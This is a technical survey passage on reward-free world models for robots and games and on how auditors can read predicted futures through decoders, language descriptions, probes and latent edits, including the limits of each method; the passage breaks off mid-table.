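A policy trained in advance, such as Dreamer's, turns the current latent state into an action in one pass without predicting any futures, so it leaves no log of them. An overseer can run the world model on the chosen action afterwards, but will have no rejected alternatives to compare the forecast with.

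### V-JEPA 2-AC: from internet video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues extended reward-free planning from simulation to physical robots. They first trained V-JEPA 2, an encoder with up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Like the original V-JEPA, it learned without action labels and could not yet predict the effect of a chosen movement.

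They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter transition model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). The training data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The researchers used less than 62 hours of it, cut into four-second clips at four frames per second. Seven numbers described the gripper's position, angle and opening, and an action was the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The training used no labels for the task or its success, and the clips included failed attempts. The model learned to predict one step ahead and also to predict a second step from its own first prediction, so its training included some of its own errors.

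Finally, the team ran the model on arms of the same type in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any new data there. Each arm had a single uncalibrated camera. The comparison system, Octo, is a policy that learns to imitate recorded actions, and the team fine-tuned it on Droid as well. These are the average success rates over both laboratories, with ten trials per task in each:

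| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With twenty trials per task, the success rates are imprecise. The agent succeeded far more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes the grasp. Chance and the different goal images presumably explain some of that gap. The overall advantage over Octo on tasks with objects is still too large to attribute to chance.

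Planning took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. The team also adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to the same planning loop. Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place trial. Such a trial lasts 18 steps, so planning takes about 72 minutes with Cosmos instead of about 5.

In this timed comparison, both planners looked only one action ahead, and one action moves the gripper by at most 13 centimetres, so they predicted only the scene after the next small movement. People supplied the longer plan. For pick-and-place, this was three goal images showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched between them after fixed numbers of steps. An overseer would have to look at the goal images to learn that the robot was about to carry a cup across the table, because no rollout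 reached that far.

The short rollouts also had visible errors. In one reaching test the correct move was 10 centimetres, but the planner's cost was lowest at about 5. With replanning, the arm can still reach the target in more steps. A harder problem arises when the robot's base is outside the picture, because the model then can't reliably match "forward" in the command to a direction in the image. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. After someone moves the camera, an auditor can't assume that the predicted directions are still right.

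### Planning compared with other ways of using the same data

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) achieved higher success rates in simulation with the same kind of loop. Using a frozen, pretrained image encoder and CEM, it reached 98% in a maze, 96% in a room divided by a wall, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% on Push-T, with 50 trials per task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained DreamerV3 without reward and planned with it in the same way, it solved every maze and wall trial but only 30% of Push-T trials. TD-MPC2, which normally relies on reward to shape its latent state, failed every trial on all four tasks.

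Much of DINO-WM's success depends on encoding each patch of the image separately. When the researchers replaced the patch encodings with a single summary vector from a similar pretrained network, Push-T success fell from 90% to 44%. Distance to a goal image is a useful score only if the encoding preserves where things are. The change made almost no difference in the maze, where little besides the agent's own position matters. DINO-WM also generalized poorly to new objects, succeeding in only 34% of trials with block shapes it had not seen in training.

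Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, asked when planning is better than training a policy directly from the same recordings. They compared their planning method, PLDM, with five policy-learning methods on 23 datasets, all from simulated navigation. PLDM adds up the distance to the goal at every step of the rollout, which favours plans that approach the goal quickly. It searches with a method related to CEM that averages all the candidates, giving better ones more weight.

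With plenty of good data, PLDM did worst. It reached the goal in 80% of trials in a two-room environment, compared with 86% to 100% for the five policy methods. After all recordings of the agent passing through the door were removed from the training data, PLDM's success rate dropped to 34%, and four of the policy methods fell to between 8% and 26%. The fifth, HILP, stayed at 100%. HILP learns a latent space in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two states, along with a policy that can move in any direction through that space. In mazes with new layouts, PLDM did best, and it was the only method that did well after training on just five layouts.

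Planning also let the researchers change the task without retraining. They gave PLDM a pursuer's position as the "goal" and flipped the sign of the cost, so the planner maximised the distance from the pursuer and the agent fled. The same model made the predictions in both tasks, so an auditor with the world model but not the cost function could not tell whether the agent was built to approach something or avoid it.

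Planning this way is slow. Evaluating PLDM took about 100 times as long as evaluating the policy methods, and Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to copy the planner where speed matters. Assran and colleagues suggest starting the search from a policy's proposal. Either change would make the log weaker evidence of why the agent acted. INTACT combines a learned mapping from goals to actions with an optional search. In the tests reported in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, cutting that search to 3.3% of the full budget did not lower success on three of four tasks. In such a system, the mapping may largely determine the action before any rollout begins.

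### When good predictions give bad plans

A planner uses distance in the latent space to measure progress, so it can fail even when the model predicts accurately. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, and the agent has to take a long walk through a door to reach it. The latent states on the two sides of the wall may still be close together. If the planner looks only a few steps ahead, standing against the wall then scores better than setting off towards the door, and the agent gets stuck.

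*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which the rollout takes a shortcut that the real environment does not allow. The success rate does not distinguish the two failures, but the difference matters to an overseer. An agent stuck at the wall has a poor plan but a true forecast, while an agent whose rollout goes through the wall has a false forecast.

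The proposed remedy, RC-aux, changes LeWorldModel's training in two ways. The model has to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, and a second network learns to estimate whether one latent state can be reached from another within $h$ steps. The labels come from the recordings. If the agent got from one state to the other in 12 steps, the pair counts as reachable for $h = 15$ and unreachable for $h = 8$. The "unreachable" label may be wrong, since a wandering agent may take 12 steps over a journey that needs only 6. The planner can then favor rollouts from which the goal appears reachable in the time left. In a task with a wall, the training and planning changes together raised the success rate from 52.8% to 83.6%. RC-aux also improved results on three of the four other tasks.

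Average prediction error can also hide errors that matter for choosing between actions. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty on its 192 latent numbers places two unrelated states about 20 units apart. An error of 0.2 is small on that scale, but if a slight push to the left and a slight push to the right lead to states only 0.1 apart, it can reverse their ranking.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model distinguishes between actions by training a small network to infer the action from two successive latent states. On three tasks, the network's accuracy on real transitions tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did. Combined with the paper's related measures, this accuracy identified the better of two models 98.81% of the time when their success rates differed by more than 5%.

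They also ran the test on transitions in which the model had predicted the second state. The action was sometimes very easy to recover from these, but the rule for recovering it failed on real transitions. The transition model receives the action as an input, so it can leave a trace of the action in its output that corresponds to nothing in the environment. Even if a model's forecasts change clearly with every action, then, an auditor can't assume that they change in the right way.

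The goal image also poses a problem because a still picture shows positions but not speeds. *FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the latent state into a configuration, such as an object's position or an arm's joint angles, and 128 other numbers that carry information such as velocity and contact. The model predicts with both parts, but the planner compares only the configuration with the goal. FIRM-WM reached 88% on a cube-moving task where LeWorldModel reached 70%, and its gains on two other tasks were smaller. The split alone may not explain the improvement, because FIRM-WM also used labels for the physical configuration and a simulator that could be reset to the same situation to test other actions.

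This design would make an audit easier because the planner scores plans in physical terms. An auditor could see that the planner chose a plan because it would put the cube two centimetres closer to its target.

### The chosen plan looks better than it is

The planner selects the candidate plan with the best predicted score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model errs in its favour, so the errors in the selected plan's rollout tend to be optimistic, even if the model's errors across all candidates are as often pessimistic as optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

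Take 100 plans that are all equally good, and let the model misjudge each one by an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Count a positive error as making a plan look better. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the largest of the 100 errors has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int x \cdot 100\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.5$$

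The winning plan therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, even though the model has no bias on the average plan. With 10 plans the gap is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Searching over more plans can make the forecast more misleading even when it doesn't make the chosen plan worse.

Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overstatement for the best of 100 is

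$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} \times 2.5$$

With $\sigma = \tau = 1$ this comes to about 1.8. When quality varies three times as much as the errors do, it falls to about 0.8. CEM tends to make this worse, because each round makes the candidates more alike, so errors play a larger part in deciding the winner. But similar candidates also tend to have similar errors, and an error that all candidates share can't help one of them win. The figure of 2.5 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any particular robot.

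Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents survived for long periods in the model but died quickly in the real game. They show how large the gap between performance in the model and in the real environment can become when training searches for behaviour that scores well in the model. Evidence from planners is less direct. On Reacher, the two-joint arm task, INTACT succeeded in 85% of trials with its full search and in 100% with 3.3% of that search. The additional rounds may have found plans that looked good only because of model errors, or they may have moved the planner away from a good starting point for some other reason. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

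For an overseer, the direction of the bias matters more than its exact size. Suppose the goal image shows the block on its outline and the cup upright beside it. If the cost compares the whole latent state, a rollout that wrongly keeps the cup upright scores better than one that correctly predicts its fall. The search then favours errors that hide the accident, and the overseer sees a predicted future that looks safer than the one the robot will cause. If the cost did not include the cup, the search would not favour errors about the cup unless they happened to occur together with favourable errors about the block. Forecasts about things outside the cost may therefore be more trustworthy than forecasts about the goal.

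One way to reduce the bias is to predict the winner's outcome again with a second model that played no part in the selection. This removes the errors that favored the winner, except those the second model shares. *Fast LeWorldModel* adds a check to the search that needs no second model. It predicts each candidate's final state both directly and through an intermediate state, and penalizes the candidate when the two predictions disagree. Average success rose from 90.5% to 92.0%, and planning time rose from 16.1 to 25.7 seconds. Because both predictions come from the same network, a plan can still avoid the penalty if the same error favors it in both.

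## Turning a predicted future into something a person can read

A person can't tell from the latent numbers in a rollout whether the cup beside the block will fall. A readout can turn those numbers into a picture, a measurement or a sentence, but every readout also adds material that the world model did not predict, so an overseer has to know which parts of the output the readout added.

### Pictures from a decoder that learned with the model

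Dreamer and its relatives learn by reconstructing their observations, so they come with a decoder. An auditor can pass each predicted latent state through the decoder and watch the results as a short video. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent of this kind called Dynalang. It receives one image and one text fragment per time step, and its decoder turns a latent state back into an image, a text fragment and a predicted reward.

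In one test, an agent in a simulated house made of grid squares read that the bottle was in the living room and that its task was to get the bottle. In the decoded rollout, the bottle came into view in the last corner of the living room, and the model predicted a reward for picking it up.

The decoder had learned to draw only what the agent sees, the three-by-three block of squares around it. While the agent was elsewhere in the house, its latent state could already contain the bottle's location, but a picture of that moment would not show it. The expectation became visible only in a rollout where the agent walked to the corner. An overseer worried about something outside the agent's view therefore has to roll out actions that bring it into view, even if the agent has no plan to go there.

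Decoders of this type usually learn by minimising squared error, which also hides unlikely outcomes. For a given latent state $z$, the image with the lowest expected error is the average of all the images that fit it:

$$\hat o(z) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]$$

Suppose the latent state gives a 95% chance that the cup is standing and a 5% chance that it is lying on its side. The best picture shows a slightly pale standing cup and, next to it, a fallen cup at 5% strength. If the cup and table normally differ by 100 brightness levels out of 256, the fallen cup differs from the table by only 5, and a person will probably miss it.

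### Why a JEPA has no picture to show

A JEPA learns without a decoder, so there is no image to inspect. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that the training discards what can't be predicted in latent space. The latent state may therefore not contain enough information to reconstruct an image.

To get pictures, researchers freeze the model and train a decoder. Assran and colleagues trained one on the Droid robot recordings to turn V-JEPA 2's encodings of real frames back into those frames, then applied it unchanged to V-JEPA 2-AC's rollouts. This needs no labels and doesn't change the planner, but it requires a separate training run. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports training a similar decoder for 100 passes over Droid.

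If the cup is missing from a decoded picture, the latent state may lack it or the decoder may have failed to draw it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) tracked the reconstruction of one held-out image while a decoder for LeWorldModel was being trained. The reconstruction kept improving although the latent state never changed, so the latent state probably already contained some of the detail missing from the early pictures.

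What a decoded picture shows also depends on which latent state it is decoded from. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a two-level model whose upper level keeps slowly changing objects and discards fast ones. A picture decoded from the upper level is therefore no evidence about where the fast objects will be, even if the lower level tracks them well.

A decoder can also add details that are not in the latent states. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of JEPA transition models for robots and visualised them with a diffusion decoder, which generates images from random noise, guided by the latent states. The decoder produces 20 frames per second from five latent states per second, so three of every four frames have no latent state of their own, and the decoder is designed to fill in the motion. If the gripper brushes the cup in one of those frames, the contact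 is inferred from the states before and after.

The remaining frames can also contain invented detail. A generative decoder trained on thousands of images of table tops can draw a sharp cup where a squared-error decoder would leave a smear, so a sharp cup doesn't show that the latent state specified one. These decoders also learn from encodings of real frames. When a rollout drifts into latent states that no real frame would produce, a generative decoder may still draw an ordinary-looking scene, which hides the error.

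Comparing models through the same decoder is more informative than looking at single pictures. Zholus and colleagues decoded rollouts from transition models with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters, using the same encoder and decoder for each. The larger models preserved objects and showed contact between gripper and object, which the smaller ones blurred. Except for any caused by the decoder's randomness, these differences must come from the transition models.

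*DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a frozen image decoder to turn a robot world model's rollouts into images. When the robot's action toggled a light switch, the lighting in the decoded scene changed. The decoder receives the predicted latent states but not the action, so the change must have been in those states.

To check the cup, an auditor can decode one latent state several times with different noise. Any details that vary come from the decoder. Details that stay the same may also come from the decoder, if it adds them every time. To test for this, the auditor can encode two photographs that differ only in the cup and see whether the decoded pictures differ in the same way.

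### Measurements and nearest photographs

If the overseer only needs to know whether the cup will stay upright, a probe can estimate its tilt from each predicted state. This requires recordings in which the tilt is known, and the estimate's reliability depends on the probe's training and controls. *H-JEPA*, for example, fits a separate small network as a probe for each object at each level. Software can check the estimated tilt for all 8,000 candidates in a planning step, which would be too many for a person to watch as films.

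However, the probe outputs a tilt for any input, including a scene without a cup or a rollout that has gone wrong. It also measures only what someone chose in advance, so an overseer using it to check the cup won't learn that the arm is about to hit a lamp.

Retrieval requires neither labels nor generating an image. The auditor encodes an archive of real photographs, finds the one whose encoding is closest to the predicted state, and shows it. The photograph can't contain an impossible object, but every detail in it comes from some past occasion.

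If knocking over the cup moves the encoding by 1 unit and the nearest photograph is 5 units away, the search has mostly matched the arm and the block. The cup in the photograph could be standing or lying. Retrieval can't show a fallen cup at all if nobody photographed one. Displaying several of the nearest photographs with their distances at least lets a person see when the match is poor.

### Descriptions in words

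In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe latent rollouts directly. Their system, FOREWARN, uses a DreamerV3 world model trained on about 300 recordings per task of a robot arm picking up things such as a cup or a bag of chips. For each proposed plan, the world model predicts 64 latent states. The system keeps a quarter of them, and an added layer converts these into inputs for Llama 3.2, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The researchers wrote descriptions of the recordings by hand and fine-tuned Llama to produce them, including details such as whether the gripper holds the cup by its handle.

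They then judged how often the descriptions of new cases were correct:

| Language model | What it received | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned (FOREWARN) | Predicted latent states | 87% | 75% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Latent states inferred from the real future | 92% | 77% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | Current image and the plan as text | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Images decoded from the rollout | 36% | 33% |
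| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Real images of the future | 61% | 43% |

Replacing the predicted states with states from the real future helped only a little, so rollout errors cause few of FOREWARN's mistakes. GPT-4o had trouble even with real images and did worse with decoded ones. Its failures don't show that images are inherently worse than latent states, because Llama was fine-tuned and GPT-4o wasn't. In one example, the weaker systems wrote that the gripper held the bag by its edge when it held the middle. Such a sentence is as fluent as a correct one, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the text alone.

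FOREWARN's training also makes it unclear whether the sentence reports the world model's forecast or Llama's. Llama was trained on predicted states paired with hand-written descriptions of what the robot actually did. Suppose the world model regularly predicts a clean grasp in situations where the real cup tips over. If anything in the latent states distinguishes those situations, Llama can learn to write that the cup tips over. This would make the forecast more accurate but mislead an overseer who wanted to know what the world model predicted. Training the language model only on encodings of real frames, then applying it to rollouts, would reduce the problem.

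Descriptions in words have a large advantage because a language model can judge them against new instructions. FOREWARN passes its descriptions of six candidate plans back to the language model, which picks the plan that best fits the user's instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to warn that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the robot still succeeded in 80% of trials. With a classifier trained to predict success from the latent states, the success rate fell from 80% to zero, because the classifier's criterion for success was fixed in training. An overseer can likewise apply a new concern to a description, as long as the description mentions the relevant detail.

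*Describe-Then-Act* (2026) does not use a rollout. Its language model, DILLO, turns a policy's internal state and planned actions into a preview of what will happen and a verdict of positive or negative. DILLO learned to do this from a larger model with access to a simulator. A full cycle of preview and correction takes 0.26 seconds, fast enough to use while a robot is working. But DILLO makes the forecast itself rather than translating one the agent made, so the preview can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the robot's policy represents.

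### Looking for symbols in V-JEPA 2

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls this general difficulty the attribution problem. When a language model or a decoder describes a latent state well, much of the description may come from its own learned knowledge. Liu instead sorts latent states into a small set of symbols, without labels or language, and tests whether the symbols vary with what is happening in the video.

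The experiment used 48 short clips of five activities. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder turned each clip into 1,568 lists of numbers, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. A second, much smaller network learned to assign each list to one of eight symbols. Liu then compared pairs of activities chosen to differ in one physical respect, such as grip angle for archery and bowling.

Only five of the eight symbols were used, and the same one dominated in every activity. It covered almost all archery clips, about 90% of bowling clips and 70% of marching clips. Out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two activities, the symbol provided 0.036 bits of information about whether a clip showed archery or bowling, and 0.117 bits about whether it showed archery or marching. Liu interprets the overlap as a sign that the encoder represents physics common to all the activities, but eight symbols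 may also be too few to separate them.

The reported $p$-values are around 0.0001 or lower, but Liu acknowledges that the tests treat patches from the same clip as independent observations. There were only nine or ten clips per activity, so the 10% of bowling clips with a different symbol amounts to about one clip. If we count clips instead of patches and assume ten per activity, Fisher's exact test gives $p = 1$ for archery against bowling and about 0.2 for archery against marching. The activities also differ in scenery, with archers outdoors and bowlers in a hall.

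The study therefore doesn't establish that V-JEPA 2's latent space contains usable symbols. It also didn't examine rollouts, because all the latent states came from real video. The attribution problem is still a good reason to distrust a fluent readout, but this experiment doesn't yet provide a replacement.

### Asking how likely an event is

Dynalang draws each predicted latent state at random from a distribution, so repeated rollouts of the same actions can differ. Lin and colleagues show two rollouts from the same history, in which the agent has read that the papers and the bottle are in the living room. In one, the papers are on the table, and the model predicts a reward for picking them up. In the other, the bottle is on the table, and the model predicts no reward for picking it up. Both rollouts fit what the agent had read, so an overseer who saw only one could wrongly conclude that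 the agent had a settled expectation about which object was on the table.

An auditor can estimate the probability the model assigns to an event by fixing the starting state and the actions, drawing many rollouts and finding the fraction that contain the event. If a cup falls in 30 of 1,000 rollouts, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%.

If the cup falls in none of the 1,000, the estimate is zero, but the model may still assign the fall a small probability $p$. The chance of drawing 1,000 independent rollouts without a fall is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

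$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model's own probability is below about 0.3%. For larger samples of $n$ rollouts, the limit is close to $3/n$, so getting it below one in a million takes about three million rollouts.

The limit depends on whether the samples are independent and on how many of the predicted falls the readout detects. If the auditor saves time by drawing 10 opening sequences and branching each into 100 endings, and the opening decides whether the cup falls, there are effectively only 10 samples and the limit rises to 26%. Even with independent samples, a readout that misses half of the predicted falls doubles the limit to about 0.6%.

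The limit applies only to the probability inside the model. The real risk could be 30% if the model learned from recordings in which nobody touched a cup, or if its latent state omits the cup. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model, the monsters stopped shooting when the randomness was set low, so a thousand rollouts at that setting would have suggested that fireballs were very rare. An auditor should therefore record the randomness setting along with the count.

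Many reward-free models can't provide a probability for an event such as a fall. LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA each return a single prediction for a given state and action, so repeated runs produce the same rollout. RoboJEPA's diffusion decoder can turn that rollout into many different videos, but the variation comes from the decoder and doesn't indicate how likely a fall is under the model.

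A single prediction can also leave out a common outcome. RoboJEPA learns by minimising absolute error, which favours the median of each latent number. Suppose one of these numbers has one value when the cup stands and another when it lies on its side, and the cup falls in 30% of similar recordings. The median is the value for a standing cup, so even a perfectly trained model would predict only a standing cup. FOREWARN has a related limitation by design, because its world model can produce several futures but the language model receives only the most likely one.

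### Explaining an agent to the people who use it

These readouts all start from an action and show what the model predicts will follow. But when a robot does something odd, its user often wants to know why it didn't do what they expected. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, try to answer that question by running a model backwards.

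They use a DreamerV3 agent with two world models. The forward model takes the action the user had expected and predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model takes that state and the action and predicts the state that should have come before. A decoder turns this earlier state into a picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to do what the user wanted. They trained the reverse model on the agent's recorded experience, played in reverse order with the rewards removed.

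They tested the pictures on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched an agent in a simple two-dimensional game fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. The recipes included strange ingredients, such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of the participants also saw the generated picture for each snapshot. All 70 then picked the cause from 16 combinations of object and event.

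| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Necessary object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Necessary object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Necessary object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about as long as the others.

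The effect is large, but the test suited the method. Singh and colleagues overfitted each agent to one unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The reverse model learned from the same layout, so its pictures largely showed the room as it had been in training, and participants could find the cause of a failure by comparing two images. An agent trained in many different kitchens has no single expected layout for the model to draw.

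The reverse model also doesn't use the policy. It predicts which states tended to come before an action in the agent's experience, which may include states where the agent took the action while exploring. An auditor can check an explanation by giving the generated state to the policy and seeing whether it outputs the action the user wanted. The higher trust scores can't replace this check, because a convincing picture could raise trust even if it doesn't show what the policy responds to.

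## Probing and editing the model's internal state

A decoded picture or generated sentence may include details that the world model never predicted. An auditor can get narrower but firmer evidence from the latent state by probing it for one quantity, such as the cup's position, or by editing that quantity and continuing the rollout.

### Training a probe and choosing controls

To train a probe for the cup's position, the auditor needs recordings that come with the true position, either from a simulator or from people who marked the cup in each frame. The auditor runs the recordings through the frozen world model and stores each latent state $z$ next to the true position $y$. Freezing matters because further training could write the position into the latent state. A linear probe has the form

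$$\hat y = w^\top z + b$$

A common way to choose the weights is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, $\sum (y-\hat y)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

The auditor should then score the probe on whole held-out episodes. Successive frames are almost identical, so a probe trained on frame 100 can get frame 101 right by memorizing frame 100.

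Controls help separate the model's contribution from the probe's. One control retrains the probe on shuffled labels, so that each latent state is paired with the position from some other moment. The held-out R-squared should then be zero or less, and a higher value points to a flaw in the test. Swapping labels between whole episodes is stricter than shuffling single frames, because it also exposes a probe that memorises neighbouring frames. Other controls apply the same kind of probe to raw pixels or to an untrained copy of the network. If a probe does just as well on the pixels, the model fails Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be *learned*.

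A linear probe succeeds only if the quantity changes steadily along one direction in the latent space, so that later parts of the network could use it with a weighted sum. Klindt and colleagues prove that every true variable has such a direction under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also find a quantity that the latent state stores in a curved form. For example, if the latent state contains the sine and cosine of the block's angle, a linear probe for the angle makes large errors, while a nonlinear one can work it out. This extra power also has a drawback, which is why Li and colleagues require the function that reads the activity to be simple.

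Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information. The latent state might record the cup's position exactly while the transition model gives it a weight of zero. The probe would then have an R-squared of 1, but the model would predict the same path for the block wherever the cup stood. The probe may also rely on a coincidence. If the cup always stood five centimetres from the outline in the recordings, a probe could locate the outline and add five centimetres. A model can also make false predictions even when a probe scores perfectly, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed with their noisy simulator.

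### An edit, step by step

Suppose that a latent state has two numbers and that a linear probe recovers the block's horizontal position in centimetres with the weights $w = (3, 4)$. The smallest change to the latent state that raises the probe's output by $\delta$ is

$$z' = z + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

For $\delta = 5$ this adds (0.6, 0.8), which raises the probe's output by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence about the model.

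To test the edit, the auditor passes $z'$ to the transition model with the same pushes as before and compares the new rollout with the old one. If the model uses this direction for the block's position, the predicted block should stay five centimetres further to the right until something touches it, and the cup should stay where it was. If the edit takes the block out of the fingertip's path, the predicted push should miss it. A shift of the same length in a random direction should not have these effects. The auditor should read the result with a decoder or a separately trained probe, because the probe that supplied the direction could be biased towards it.

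Even a perfect probe can give a poor direction for an edit. Suppose the first latent number is the block's position plus the cup's, and the second is the cup's position. The perfect probe for the block subtracts the second number from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. To move the represented block four centimetres to the right, an edit along $w$ adds 2 to the first number and subtracts 2 from the second. This also moves the represented cup two centimetres to the left. To move only the block, the auditor would have to add 4 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. The auditor could find that direction by comparing the latent states of scenes that differ only in the block's position.

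An auditor can also leave the latent state alone and change only the action. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the recent history fixed, varied the action and plotted how the predicted latent state changed. The changes stayed close together in LeWorldModel but separated clearly by action in Delta-JEPA, their own reward-free model. Delta-JEPA trains an extra network to recover the action from the difference between successive latent states, which pushes the encoder to make the effects of actions distinct. On a cube-moving task, it succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with 64% for LeWorldModel. As with the ATM test, a model can respond clearly to an action and still predict its effect incorrectly.

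### Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes and edits two world models for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete symbols, or tokens, and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. Both models belong to reinforcement learning agents, so neither is a pure example of reward-free learning.

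Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game, read the true positions from the game's memory and trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer. Five-fold cross-validation supplied the scores, with each fifth of the data serving once as the test set. These are the R-squared values for Breakout, taken from the best layer of each model:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
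|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

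The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, because a linear probe can also recover both from raw pixels. The ball is better evidence of learning, since the pixel probe failed on it. Still, an R-squared of 0.58 for its vertical position means the typical error is about 65% of what it would be if the probe always guessed the average. The ball was easier to locate in Pong, where linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

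The controls have weaknesses. The probes on the untrained network failed even on the paddle and the score, which can be recovered almost perfectly from the pixels, so they may have failed for reasons unrelated to what the network learns in training. Zhang also doesn't specify whether frames from one episode stayed in the same fold.

Probing the part of IRIS that compresses single frames already gave an R-squared of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. The probes therefore reveal much more about how IRIS encodes a frame than about what the transformer does with it. In one late stage of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the same quantity scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. An auditor using only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that this stage no longer encoded the ball's position.

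Zhang then shifted the activity in layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted next tokens changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The correlation between the size of the shift and the size of the change was 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. But almost any direction would give a similar figure. For small shifts $\alpha$, this divergence grows with $\alpha^2$, and for values of $\alpha$ spread evenly upwards from zero

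$$\mathrm{corr}(\alpha, \alpha^2) = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{4} \approx 0.97$$

The study reports no shifts in random directions for comparison, and it didn't check whether the predicted ball moved the way the edit implied. The comparison between the paddle and the ball is more informative. At the same strength, a shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as one along a ball direction. That suggests the next tokens depend more on the paddle, although the paddle also covers more of the screen.

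For the ablation test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average token or a random one. The three methods ranked the tokens in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. In Breakout, replacing the token for the corner that contains the score and bricks did the most damage, changing about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang concludes that tokens containing game objects matter most, but also reports a correlation of 0.56 between the damage and "ball distance". Read literally, the correlation means tokens further from the ball mattered more, which fits the importance of the corner but is hard to reconcile with any special role for the ball. In Pong the correlation was only 0.13.

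### Physics inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of several frozen video encoders, including three sizes of V-JEPA 2. One test paired videos of possible events with videos of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 could hardly distinguish the two. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. V-JEPA 2-AC plans with the encoder's output, so an auditor who finds a physical quantity in a middle layer can't assume that it is equally clear in the output used for planning.

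The researchers also made 392 short videos of a rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became readable only at the same one-third depth. To find out what this depended on, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches. They blocked it only between nearby patches, and only in the layers around the transition:

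| Attention blocked | Direction (R-squared) | Possible or impossible | Still-image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
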